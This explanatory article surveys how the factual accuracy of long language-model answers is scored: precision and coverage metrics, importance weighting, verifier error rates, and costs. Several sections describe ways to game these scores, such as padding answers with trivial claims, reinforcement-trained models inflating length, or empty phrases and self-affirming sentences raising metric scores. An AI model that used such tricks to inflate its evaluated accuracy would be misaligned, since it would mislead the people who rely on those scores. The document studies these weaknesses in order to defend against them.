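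The system was tested on 215 questions in four sets. The first set was used to choose the prompts and settings. The third came from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide on treatment for real patients.

| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False facts caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
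| Alarms that were correct | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

More answers improved than got worse in every set, but outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the false facts. Vladika and colleagues argue that the neurology results rule out overfitting because they resemble those of the second set. However, both results are well below those of the tuning set, as one would expect if the prompts suited that set best.

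The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract is MedGemma's result on the tuning set. MedGemma is Google's open medical model. GPT-4o caught 50% of hallucinations on that set and 38%, 25% and 0% on the others. The study counts hallucinations separately from other inaccuracies, and they made up at most about 2% of the facts, so each percentage is based on ten cases or fewer. MedGemma also improved more answers than GPT-4o on the tuning set (30% against 20%), but when it wrongly flagged a correct fact, its rewrite made the fact false in 44% of cases.

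The best result, improvement in half of the tumour-board answers, has the weakest evidence. Only one medically trained rater judged those answers, and that rater's supervisor had written the system's prompts. Four physicians judged the second set without knowing one another's ratings, with a fifth to break ties. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the tumour-board gain was large because no guideline passage answers such cases directly, which leaves more to correct. This is plausible, but independent raters still need to confirm the gain.

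A model can also correct an answer without splitting it into facts. In self-refine, it criticises its own answer as a whole and then revises it. Vladika and colleagues compared self-refine with fact-checking on AMEGA, a benchmark of 135 questions about 20 patient cases, with GPT-4o grading the answers against 1,337 criteria. Fact-checking raised GPT-4o's own score by 1.1 points, and self-refine raised it by 2.9. For a small Llama model, fact-checking added 4.4 points and self-refine added 0.8. For three recent Gemini models, the two methods did not differ significantly. Self-refine may help a strong model more because it can add missing content, whereas fact-checking mainly corrects what is already there.

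Fact-checking does have the advantage of linking each fact to a guideline passage. GPT-4o ranked the right passage first in 75% of cases and in its top three in 92%. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this form more than those with conventional explanations. That extra trust is an improvement only if the links and verdicts are reliable. Half of the false facts passed the check, which a doctor who sees a list of checked facts may not expect.

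### Recent scores on the public prompts

AI companies have used the LongFact and FActScore prompts to advertise progress, usually with their own graders. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the LongFact answers with o3 instead of SAFE, and also used o3 to grade the biographies. The grading instructions allow up to three web searches per claim. They also include a useful rule that if the evidence contradicts a claim but not the original response, the error came from splitting the response into claims and doesn't count.

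The table shows the share of claims that were wrong. The last row comes from real ChatGPT conversations, which a separate grader checked.

| Prompts | GPT-5, reasoning mode | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact concepts, no web access | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| LongFact objects, no web access | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| LongFact concepts, web access | 0.7% | 4.5% | not reported |
| LongFact objects, web access | 0.8% | 5.1% | not reported |
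| Real conversations, web access | 4.5% | 12.7% | 12.9% |

GPT-5 clearly improves on o3 in every row. But OpenAI found that GPT-4o, a much older model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5 on LongFact and nearly three times as many in real conversations. Web access differed between the two tests, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who had only the LongFact figures would have picked the wrong model. *MAD-Fact* (2025), which ran its own LongFact comparison, also found that strong reasoning or coding ability did not guarantee better factuality.

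Even with web access, GPT-5's error rate in real conversations was about six times its rate on LongFact, so LongFact is a poor guide to how often a user will meet an error. Error rates on LongFact are also now so low that the grader's mistakes could account for the differences between good models. People who rechecked the judgments of the grader used for real conversations agreed with only 75% of them, although OpenAI found that the grader was often right when they disagreed.

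The wording of the request also matters. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, reports that when researchers asked two models for longer answers to LongFact prompts, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 83.6% to 12.3% for one and from 72.8% to 14.8% for the other. GPT-5 mini assigned the labels from memory, so part of the drop could be an artefact. Still, two companies that word the request differently may get very different results from the same prompts.

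The name of a score can be misleading. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) uses "FActScore" for an error rate, so lower is better, the reverse of the original. According to VentureBeat, the rate on 500 biography questions, with web search and without extended reasoning, fell from 9.89% for the previous model to 2.97%. That is an improvement by xAI's own measure, but the result can't be compared directly with GPT-5's rate of 1.0% with web access, because the graders differed and GPT-5 was in its reasoning mode.

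OpenAI has since moved from both sets of prompts to harder material. The hallucination tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations in which people had reported a factual error by an earlier model. They measure whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures, but because the conversations were chosen for their errors, errors are far more common in these tests than in ordinary use. For medical questions, the card uses HealthBench, which grades whole answers against lists of criteria. An answer can score well and still include a false statement that no criterion covers.

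## Scoring omissions, importance and padding

Factual precision ignores omissions and counts every claim equally. A model can therefore raise its score by generating very few claims or by adding uninformative ones. The response about the invented patient has a precision of two in five if the old dose counts as correct. Adding five sentences such as "She is a patient" and "She has a medical record" would raise precision to seven in ten, although the errors about metformin and allergies would remain. The false claim that she has no drug allergies also lowers the score no more than a wrong date for a routine appointment would.

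### F1@K: a target number of facts

The researchers who built SAFE also proposed a score that penalises short responses. Let *n* be the number of claims in a response, *S* the number that the source supports, and *K* the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the calculation as follows:

precision = *S* / *n*

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* is 0

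The last line is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. *FactAlign* describes this score as harder to exploit than precision, because a model can't score well by making only a few safe statements.

The choice of *K* can determine which of two responses scores higher. Suppose the source supports all five claims in a short response and 24 of the 40 claims in a long one.

| *K* | Short response | Long response |
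|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The order reverses between 8 and 9, although neither response has changed and the long one still contains 16 unsupported claims.

Real models can differ in the same way. *HalluLens* uses a *K* of 32 for questions based on Wikipedia pages. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65.2% and Claude 3 Sonnet 57.0%, but Sonnet made more supported claims, and both scored 58.5 on F1@32. A much lower *K* would have put Haiku ahead, and a much higher one would probably have put Sonnet ahead.

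For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set *K* for each type of prompt to the median number of claims the tested models made. A model's score can therefore fall because the comparison now includes models that make more claims. *Beyond Precision* objects that model behaviour can't show how many facts a good answer needs, since this depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that even a well-chosen *K* doesn't identify the missing facts.

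F1@K also doesn't penalize padding. Adding a true claim never lowers the score and usually raises it, however trivial the claim is. A response containing only the five empty sentences about the patient would get a perfect F1@5.

### Coverage: a list of expected facts

Coverage avoids this problem because it depends on particular facts instead of a number:

coverage = facts conveyed / (facts conveyed + facts missing)

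The response about the invented patient conveys one of the five entries in her record, so its coverage is 20%. The five empty sentences would score zero. Like precision, coverage depends on how finely someone splits the text. If the metformin entry became three facts (she was prescribed metformin, the dose was 500 mg twice daily, she stopped on 3 May), the record would have seven, and the response would convey three of them, or 43%.

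The list of expected facts can come from source documents. Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding what a response leaves out of a set of documents:

- The first splits the response and the documents into atomic statements, then checks which statements entail which others.
- The second writes questions about the texts, answers them from the response and from the documents, and compares the answers.
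- The third gives a language model the question, the documents and the response, and has it list the covered and missing facts directly.

People inspected 50 outputs from each method and found 48% of the first method's outputs fully correct, 66% of the second's and 88% of the third's. Splitting both texts did worst, probably because the model compared isolated statements without their context. It also requires many comparisons, with 15,900 needed for 30 statements from the response and 100 from the documents.

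The direct method's accuracy varied more with the choice of model than the question method's did. In long documents, it also sometimes failed to match two differently worded statements of the same fact, which would be a problem with a long patient record. For the same answers by one open model, the direct method gave an average coverage of 83% and the question method gave 71%, probably because the questions picked out more details.

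Other researchers take the expected facts from reference answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a model that was asked why English is not the official language of the United States and replied that the country has no official language at the federal level. Everything in the reply was correct, so precision was 100%, but it gave no reasons, and coverage was 34%.

Their benchmark shows how much the reference matters to the score. For 447 questions from Reddit, the expected facts came from human-written answers. For another 649 prompts, they came from answers by four language models, with unsupported claims removed. GPT-4o covered 17% of the expected facts in the first group and 77% in the second. It had helped write the second set of references, but Mistral 7B had not, and its coverage also rose, from 13% to 52%. The questions differed as well, so the references may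 not explain the whole gap between the groups, but that gap is far larger than any difference between models within either group.

*Beyond Precision* builds its lists of expected facts from retrieved web pages or Wikipedia articles, and concludes that current models do much better on precision than on coverage. That conclusion depends on the prompts, since three of the six models had higher coverage than precision on LongFact. The biography figures also look too low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 8%, whereas Amatya and colleagues found web support for about 35% of its claims on similar prompts. The retrieved evidence was probably incomplete, and any fact missing from it would also be missing from the list.

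### Discounting repetition and the obvious

Core, a filter that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *CORE*, works on precision instead. It comes between the decomposer and the verifier and selects the claims worth checking. Each claim *c* gets a weight:

weight(*c*) = −log P(*c* | what is obviously true)

Core uses a short list of obvious truths for each type of text. For biographies, the list might include that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model estimates how likely each claim is, given these statements. A claim that follows from them has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, and Core drops it. From the remaining claims, it selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. Core also limits the share of selected claims that the response didn't make.

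Suppose a response about the invented patient yields these four claims, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Selected | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a patient | 1.00 | 0.0 | no | yes |
| She has diabetes | 0.10 | 2.3 | no | yes |
| She has type 2 diabetes | 0.08 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| She takes metformin | 0.07 | 2.7 | yes | no |

Three of the four claims are supported, so ordinary precision is 3/4. Core drops the first claim because it is obvious and the second because the third entails it. One of the remaining two claims is supported, so precision falls to 1/2.

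Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by training two models to produce padding: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a version of Mistral 7B. They trained one copy of each to state the obvious and another to repeat easy facts. The table shows the factual precision of their biographies, as measured by FActScore.

| Text | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
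| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2 scored higher than a much better model by saying almost nothing. GPT-2 did worse at repetition, perhaps because a model has to know a true fact before it can repeat one. In another test, the researchers falsified about half the supported claims in normal biographies, then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted texts scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

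The filter makes the score harder to interpret, though. A text can score low because its claims are false or because the filter keeps few of them. Core also tends to keep the most detailed version of a claim. If a response gives the right drug and dose but the wrong frequency, Core may keep only the full statement, which fails, so the correct details don't count toward the score. TriQua gives partial credit for such details. Like ordinary precision, Core can't detect omissions.

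Coverage used alone encourages padding, as Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on medical questions. Each question came with a weighted list of points that a good answer should include, and in the standard method the reward was the weighted share of points covered. Their own reward, FORK, combines coverage with a strict form of precision, in which a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary:

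reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage, and a β of 1, as in the last row below, gives the ordinary harmonic mean.

| Model | Coverage | Precision | Length compared with original | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Trained on coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Trained with FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

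Training on coverage alone made the answers more complete, but nearly four times as long and much worse overall. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage without the loss of precision. All these judgements came from GPT-5.4, so they may not match the preferences of patients or doctors.

FORK gives each expected point one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit passes a threshold set by a language model. If three sentences report the patient's reaction to penicillin, each gets a third of a credit. With a threshold of one half, all three would fail unless they also addressed other points, so a response that repeats a fact can lose the credit it would have received for stating it once.

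### Giving some facts more weight

An expected fact can also count for more or less depending on its importance. In *Beyond Precision*, a language model rates each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. With both ratings counting equally, the formulas are:

importance = (relevance − 1) / 4 + (salience − 1) / 4

weighted coverage = importance of the facts conveyed / importance of all expected facts

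Suppose a doctor wants a summary of the invented patient's record before prescribing an antibiotic. The ratings are made up.

| Entry | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Metformin, stopped on 3 May | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Rash after penicillin | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| No chest pain | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Mother had breast cancer | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |

The response conveys only the diabetes, so its weighted coverage is 1.50 out of 5.50, or 27%. A response that conveyed only the penicillin rash would score 36%, and one with only the absence of chest pain would score 5%. Without weights, all three would score 20%. *Beyond Precision* found that models covered a larger share of the most important facts than of the full list.

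*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) presents VITAL, a set of measures that factor importance into precision as well. A language model labels each claim in a response as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, whether or not the claim is true. Using another prompt, a model lists the facts that an answer should include, based on source documents, and labels each as vital or okay.

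vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims

vital coverage = vital expected facts conveyed / all vital expected facts

Two further measures are simple alarms. One goes off if any vital claim lacks support, and the other if any vital fact is missing.

Suppose a response makes 20 claims about the patient, four of them vital, and the only error is the vital claim "She has no drug allergies". Ordinary precision is 95%, but vital precision is 75% and the first alarm goes off. If the only error were the date of a routine appointment, ordinary precision would still be 95%, but vital precision would be 100%.

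To test the measures, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions. They then had it make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. In an answer about Geronimo, for example, the falsified copy changed his tribe from Apache to Sioux. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
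|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital coverage | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Alarm for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Alarm for a missing vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore didn't fall when the answer to the question was omitted, and it fell by only six points when the answer was wrong. Vital precision fell by 24 points for wrong answers but barely changed for omissions. Vital coverage fell by almost half.

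The first alarm flagged nearly 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may contain real errors, but a reviewer would still have to check them all. The second alarm barely distinguished the originals from answers with the key fact removed.

All the measures did worse on open-ended requests such as "Tell me a bio of F. Scott Fitzgerald". Vital precision fell by only seven points when the key fact was false. The original answers to these requests averaged 11 vital claims, compared with four for single-answer questions, so one altered claim had less effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a person's occupation is more important to a biography than their birthplace.

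### Key facts chosen by clinicians

In medicine, a doctor can decide which facts matter for each patient. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) had senior physicians name three facts that a good discharge summary must include for each of 30 hospital stays at Stanford. These were mostly new diagnoses, changes in treatment and follow-up plans, such as the removal of a small skin cancer the next week. The physicians took the facts from the summary in the patient's file and could use suggestions from a language model. This method doesn't require splitting the notes into facts, a task on which models differ widely.

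The score is the share of key facts that a generated summary includes. If a physician chose the diabetes, the end of the metformin treatment and the penicillin rash as the invented patient's key facts, the summary would score one out of three. If the physician chose the mother's breast cancer instead of the diabetes, it would score zero.

A jury of ten language models votes on whether a summary includes each fact. A separate vote covers whether the summary contradicts it. To test the first vote, seven physicians independently judged 60 generated summaries, half from a system built on GPT-4o and half from one built on DeepSeek-R1. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

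kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 80%. For the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority verdict was 81%, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. For the DeepSeek summaries, the jury's kappa was 75%, only two points above a single physician's.

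The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's 81% runs from 66% to 92%. The researchers decided in advance to call the jury no worse than a physician if it was less than 10 points behind. They report that it met this standard for both systems, but the DeepSeek result is less secure because the interval for the difference extends to 11 points behind. The jury also has the advantage of combining ten votes, while a physician has only one, and no single model agreed with the physicians as well as the whole jury did.

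Omissions need their own measure because they were more common than contradictions in every system tested. Depending on the system, summaries contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts. Given all the notes in one prompt, GPT-4o included only 48% of the key facts. A workflow that went through the notes one by one and revised the summary each time raised this to 65%. However, three facts can't represent a whole hospital stay, and the method won't detect the omission of anything the physician didn't name.

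### The objection about judgement

Every remedy here requires a judgment about what matters, and part of the appeal of factual precision is that it seems not to need one. Someone has to choose *K*, the expected facts, the list of obvious truths or the importance labels, and a developer could choose whichever makes its own model look best. Having a language model make the choice doesn't remove the problem. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, the verdicts of the model that graded answers during training correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three stronger models on whether a sentence was correct, but at only 0.53 on whether it was necessary. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of key facts is subjective. They measured how well physicians agreed on whether a summary included a fact, but not whether different physicians would have chosen the same facts.

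Equal weighting is also a choice. It treats a penicillin allergy as no more important than an appointment date, which doctors would not accept. In practice the weights aren't even equal. If a decomposer splits the metformin claim into three facts, that prescription counts three times as much as the allergy, although nobody chose that weighting.

The reply is right that no score is neutral, and an explicit weight at least gives critics something to dispute. But that doesn't justify any particular weight, and the results for different values of *K* and different references show how much the choice can matter. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing their choices before they see any responses, having more than one person name the key facts, and reporting precision and coverage separately as well as combined. They can also repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices, which will leave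 some comparisons unchanged. For example, if two summaries of the patient's record are identical except that one also mentions the penicillin rash, that summary has higher coverage under any weights that count the rash.

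## How accurate the automatic check is, and what it costs

An automatic check can match the average score people would give, rank several systems correctly, or reach the right verdict on each claim, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than their LLaMA ensemble did, yet the ensemble's average was closer to the human score for two of the three systems they tested. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which raised its average, while the ensemble's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

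### How two error rates turn into a score

Two rates describe a verifier's mistakes. The false-support rate, *a*, is the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly passes as supported. The false-rejection rate, *b*, is the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. If *p* is the true factual precision of a text, the verifier will on average report:

estimated score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

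The first term counts the supported claims that pass, and the second counts the unsupported claims that slip through with them.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which the source supports 950. A verifier with a false-support rate of 40% and a false-rejection rate of 2% passes 931 of the 950 supported claims and 20 of the 50 unsupported ones. It reports a precision of 95.1%, almost exactly the true 95%, but it misses 40% of the errors, and 19 of the 49 claims it flags (39%) are false alarms.

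The table applies the same verifier to texts of different quality.

| True precision | Estimated score | Errors passed, per 1,000 claims | Claims flagged, per 1,000 | False alarms among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.6% | 120 | 194 | 7% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 80 | 136 | 12% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 20 | 49 | 39% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 4 | 26 | 77% |

The estimate is accurate only when *p* is near 95%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). A developer who tested this verifier on a very accurate model would think the verifier was unbiased, and would then overrate a weak model by more than ten percentage points. Nearly all the verifier's flags on a poor text are real errors, but three in four of its flags on an excellent text are false alarms.

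Rearranging the formula shows what happens to comparisons:

estimated score = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

With these rates, the factor in brackets is 0.58, so two systems whose true scores are ten points apart appear only 5.8 points apart. This could explain why the FActScore estimators understated the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. The systems stay in the right order as long as the verifier's error rates are the same for both.

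The automatic check may rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A has a true precision of 90% and system B 88%, and the verifier passes 98% of the correct facts from each. If it also passes 40% of A's errors and 70% of B's, because B's errors are closer to the source's wording, A scores 92.2% and B scores 94.6%.

### Error rates on human-labelled claims

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured both rates for two OpenAI models and three small models from the MiniCheck series, which were trained for the task. They used 11 sets of claims with human labels, one of which they divided into four. Most of the claims are whole sentences, and each comes with its source document, so the test covers only the verdict, not the splitting or the search.

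| Verifier | False support, average (range over 14 sets) | False rejection, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34% (15–71%) | 12% (2–32%) |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 31% (9–70%) | 16% (6–47%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% (12–59%) | 21% (7–39%) |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 31% (9–59%) | 24% (9–51%) |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24% (9–66%) | 29% (10–65%) |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably do better. The range of each verifier's false-support rates matters more than the average. The highest rate is roughly five to eight times the lowest, so a rate measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another.

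Leaderboards usually rank verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. This average doesn't show which kind of mistake a verifier makes more often. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same balanced accuracy (61% and 60%), but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 47% of the unsupported claims and rejected 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke accepted 33% and rejected 47%. By the formula, a text with a true precision of 80% would score 64% with GPT-4 Turbo and 49% with Bespoke.

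Something similar happened with real summaries of interviews. Human labellers marked 18.6% to 20.4% of the claims by each of six summarisers as unsupported. The rates were 6.3% to 12.7% when GPT-4 Turbo did the checking and 29.7% to 35.6% with MiniCheck-RoBERTa, though the two checkers' balanced accuracy was again almost identical.

The error is larger when the check is used to decide whether a summary contains any unsupported claim. For one summariser, people found such a claim in 49% of the summaries, GPT-4 Turbo in 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa in 79%. On that measure, people's judgements placed this summariser last of the six, while GPT-4 Turbo's placed it first. The samples are small, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

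The verifiers ranked systems more reliably than this example suggests. Godbole and Jia checked whether each verifier agreed with the human labels on which pairs of systems differed by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong about 20%. These errors were either differences that the human labels didn't show or failures to find differences that they did. No verifier rated a system significantly better than another when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. However, most of the pairs were too close to separate even with human labels, so there were few chances for such a reversal.

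Agreement was poorest on individual claims. In five of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either GPT-4 Turbo or Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were flagged by both. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with each verifier.

### Correcting a biased score

If *a* and *b* are known, the formula can be solved for the true precision:

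*p* = (estimated score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Godbole and Jia tried this on responses from six systems to four kinds of task. They used the human labels for one system to measure the two rates, then corrected the scores of the other five. They also tried moving the verifier's threshold, the probability above which it classifies a claim as supported. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from those based on human labels, in percentage points, averaged over the choice of labelled system.

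| Task | No correction | Formula | Threshold set to match the average | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses from data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made three of the four estimates worse, and it did the most harm when the labelled system was the most accurate one. In that case, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 points to 65.6.

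An accurate system makes too few errors to measure the false-support rate. Suppose someone labels 100 claims from the model with 95% precision and finds five unsupported. The verifier passes two of the five on average, but it has about an 8% chance of passing four. The measured rate would then be 80% instead of 40%, and the correction would turn a score of 95.1% into 84%. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

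Setting the threshold to match the human average worked on all four tasks, although one estimate was still 16 points off. This method needs a verifier that returns a probability, and it improves only the average. It sets the threshold where false support and false rejection cancel out, but a different threshold may give better verdicts. As the last column shows, thresholds that gave the most balanced verdicts on the labelled system made the averages much less accurate on the other systems.

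### False support when the checker has to search

A full check also has to list the claims and find the evidence. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compare several complete methods with their own, in which a single model handles the whole response:

1. The model lists the claims, gives each a confidence level (high, medium or low) and groups those about the same person, thing or topic.
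2. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them from memory.
3. Otherwise it runs one web search for the whole group and writes a one-line memo of what it found.
4. It judges every claim in the group against the memo, which stays in view for later groups.

The model learned this from 1,447 worked examples written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude had the correct labels while writing the examples, but it had to reach each verdict from evidence or common knowledge, without mentioning that it had been given the labels.

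The comparison uses two benchmarks. The first, FaStFact-Bench, has human labels and was not used in training. The second is a test set from VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore. The test set's labels come from VeriScore's automatic pipeline (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025, *VERIFASTSCORE*). The older search methods ran on GPT-4.1, except VeriFastScore, which has its own trained model.

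| Method | False support, VeriFastScore set (automatic labels) | False support, FaStFact-Bench (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore pipeline | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer (trained Qwen3-8B) | 42% | 36% |

Even the best methods wrongly accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Training a small Qwen model cut the share it accepted from about 90% to around 40%. But the result depends on the model. A version of EAVer built on Llama 3.1 accepted 41% on the first benchmark, whose training data it had been trained on, and 59% on FaStFact-Bench.

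A checker could lower its false-support rate by rejecting more claims, so Zheng and colleagues also report macro-F1, which reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer, a small trained model with search, scored 74.1, slightly better than the 72.2 scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model working from memory. VeriFastScore scored 65.0. The comparison doesn't include a strong recent model with search, which might beat all three.

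The column with automatic labels is less reliable. VeriScore's own pipeline produced those labels, but when Zheng and colleagues reran VeriScore with GPT-4.1, it accepted 55% of the claims labeled unsupported. The model and the search results had probably changed in between. A checker that disagrees with these labels is therefore not always wrong.

Human labels contain errors too, and a few can distort the measured false-support rate considerably. Suppose the annotators in the 1,000-claim example wrongly label 1% of the supported claims as unsupported. That adds about ten claims to the 50 real errors, and the verifier will rightly pass nearly all of them, so its measured false-support rate rises from 40% to 49%. Annotators also disagree sometimes. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 claims using search results, and all three gave the same label to 82% of the claims.

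The test also makes the methods look better than they are because it counts only claims whose wording roughly matches a labelled claim. If a method never lists a false statement as a claim, its false-support rate doesn't rise, although a reader would still see the statement. The methods also word their claims differently, so the test scores each method on a somewhat different set of claims.

### Wording that sways the verdict

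Some of these mistakes depend on how closely a claim's wording matches the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the greatest overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source. Both mistakes could occur with the invented patient's record. "She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" repeats the record almost exactly but is wrong because she has stopped taking it. "She is allergic to a drug" is a fair reading of "rash after penicillin" but shares no words with it.

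Verifiers can wrongly reject supported claims when the evidence is spread across a long document. Many can read only a short text, so they divide the source into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. Godbole and Jia isolated the effect of chunking by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with and without dividing the documents into chunks of 500 tokens. On a set of Wikipedia sentences, chunking raised false rejections from 16% to 36%, while false support fell only from 14% to 10%. A claim that combines a diagnosis from one note with a date from another would be at particular risk of false rejection.

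Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether empty phrases could raise a score. They replaced summaries with the fragment "the document discusses" and scored it with six metrics that compare a summary with its source. The fragment contains no facts, but four of the metrics scored it more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised these metrics' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did.

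In one example, picked for its large effect, a summary gave the date the PlayStation 4 went on sale in Britain. Adding a sentence that said the summary matched the document raised the summary's score on the AlignScore metric from 0.33 to 0.76.

Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning could also lower its score. The trained metrics MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a sentence a lower score when the rewording used a negation, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed".

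Most of these metrics score a summary as a whole or sentence by sentence, so the results don't transfer directly to atomic facts. When a verifier checks one claim at a time, an empty sentence elsewhere in the response can't change its verdict on that claim. That sentence can only add a claim to the list, which is the padding problem that Core addresses. Methods that process the whole response at once, such as VeriFastScore and EAVer, lack this protection. The tests do apply to the small trained verifiers, since MiniCheck models often serve in that role.

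The empty phrases barely affected GPT-4o mini, which was prompted rather than specially trained, but its own knowledge sometimes influenced its judgments. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to state something false, along with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but unsupported by it. It preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. The effect is small, but the check is meant to judge a text against the chosen source, not the model's own knowledge.

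### What one check costs

The cost of checking a response has two parts. One grows with the number of sentences to split, the other with the number of claims to verify:

cost = sentences × price of splitting one + claims × (searches per claim × price of a search + model calls per claim × price of a call)

Rajendhran and colleagues give figures for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore makes one model call to split each sentence, then one search and one more model call per claim. SAFE makes up to eight model calls and five searches per claim, because each search query needs its own call.

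| Method | Model calls for splitting | Model calls for checking | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 14 | up to 184 | up to 115 |
| VeriScore | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| VeriFastScore | 1, which also does the checking | – | 14 |

Zheng and colleagues counted searches on their own test data and found the same ranking. SAFE made 107 searches per response, the FActScore pipeline 36, VeriScore 19, VeriFastScore 16 and EAVer about three.

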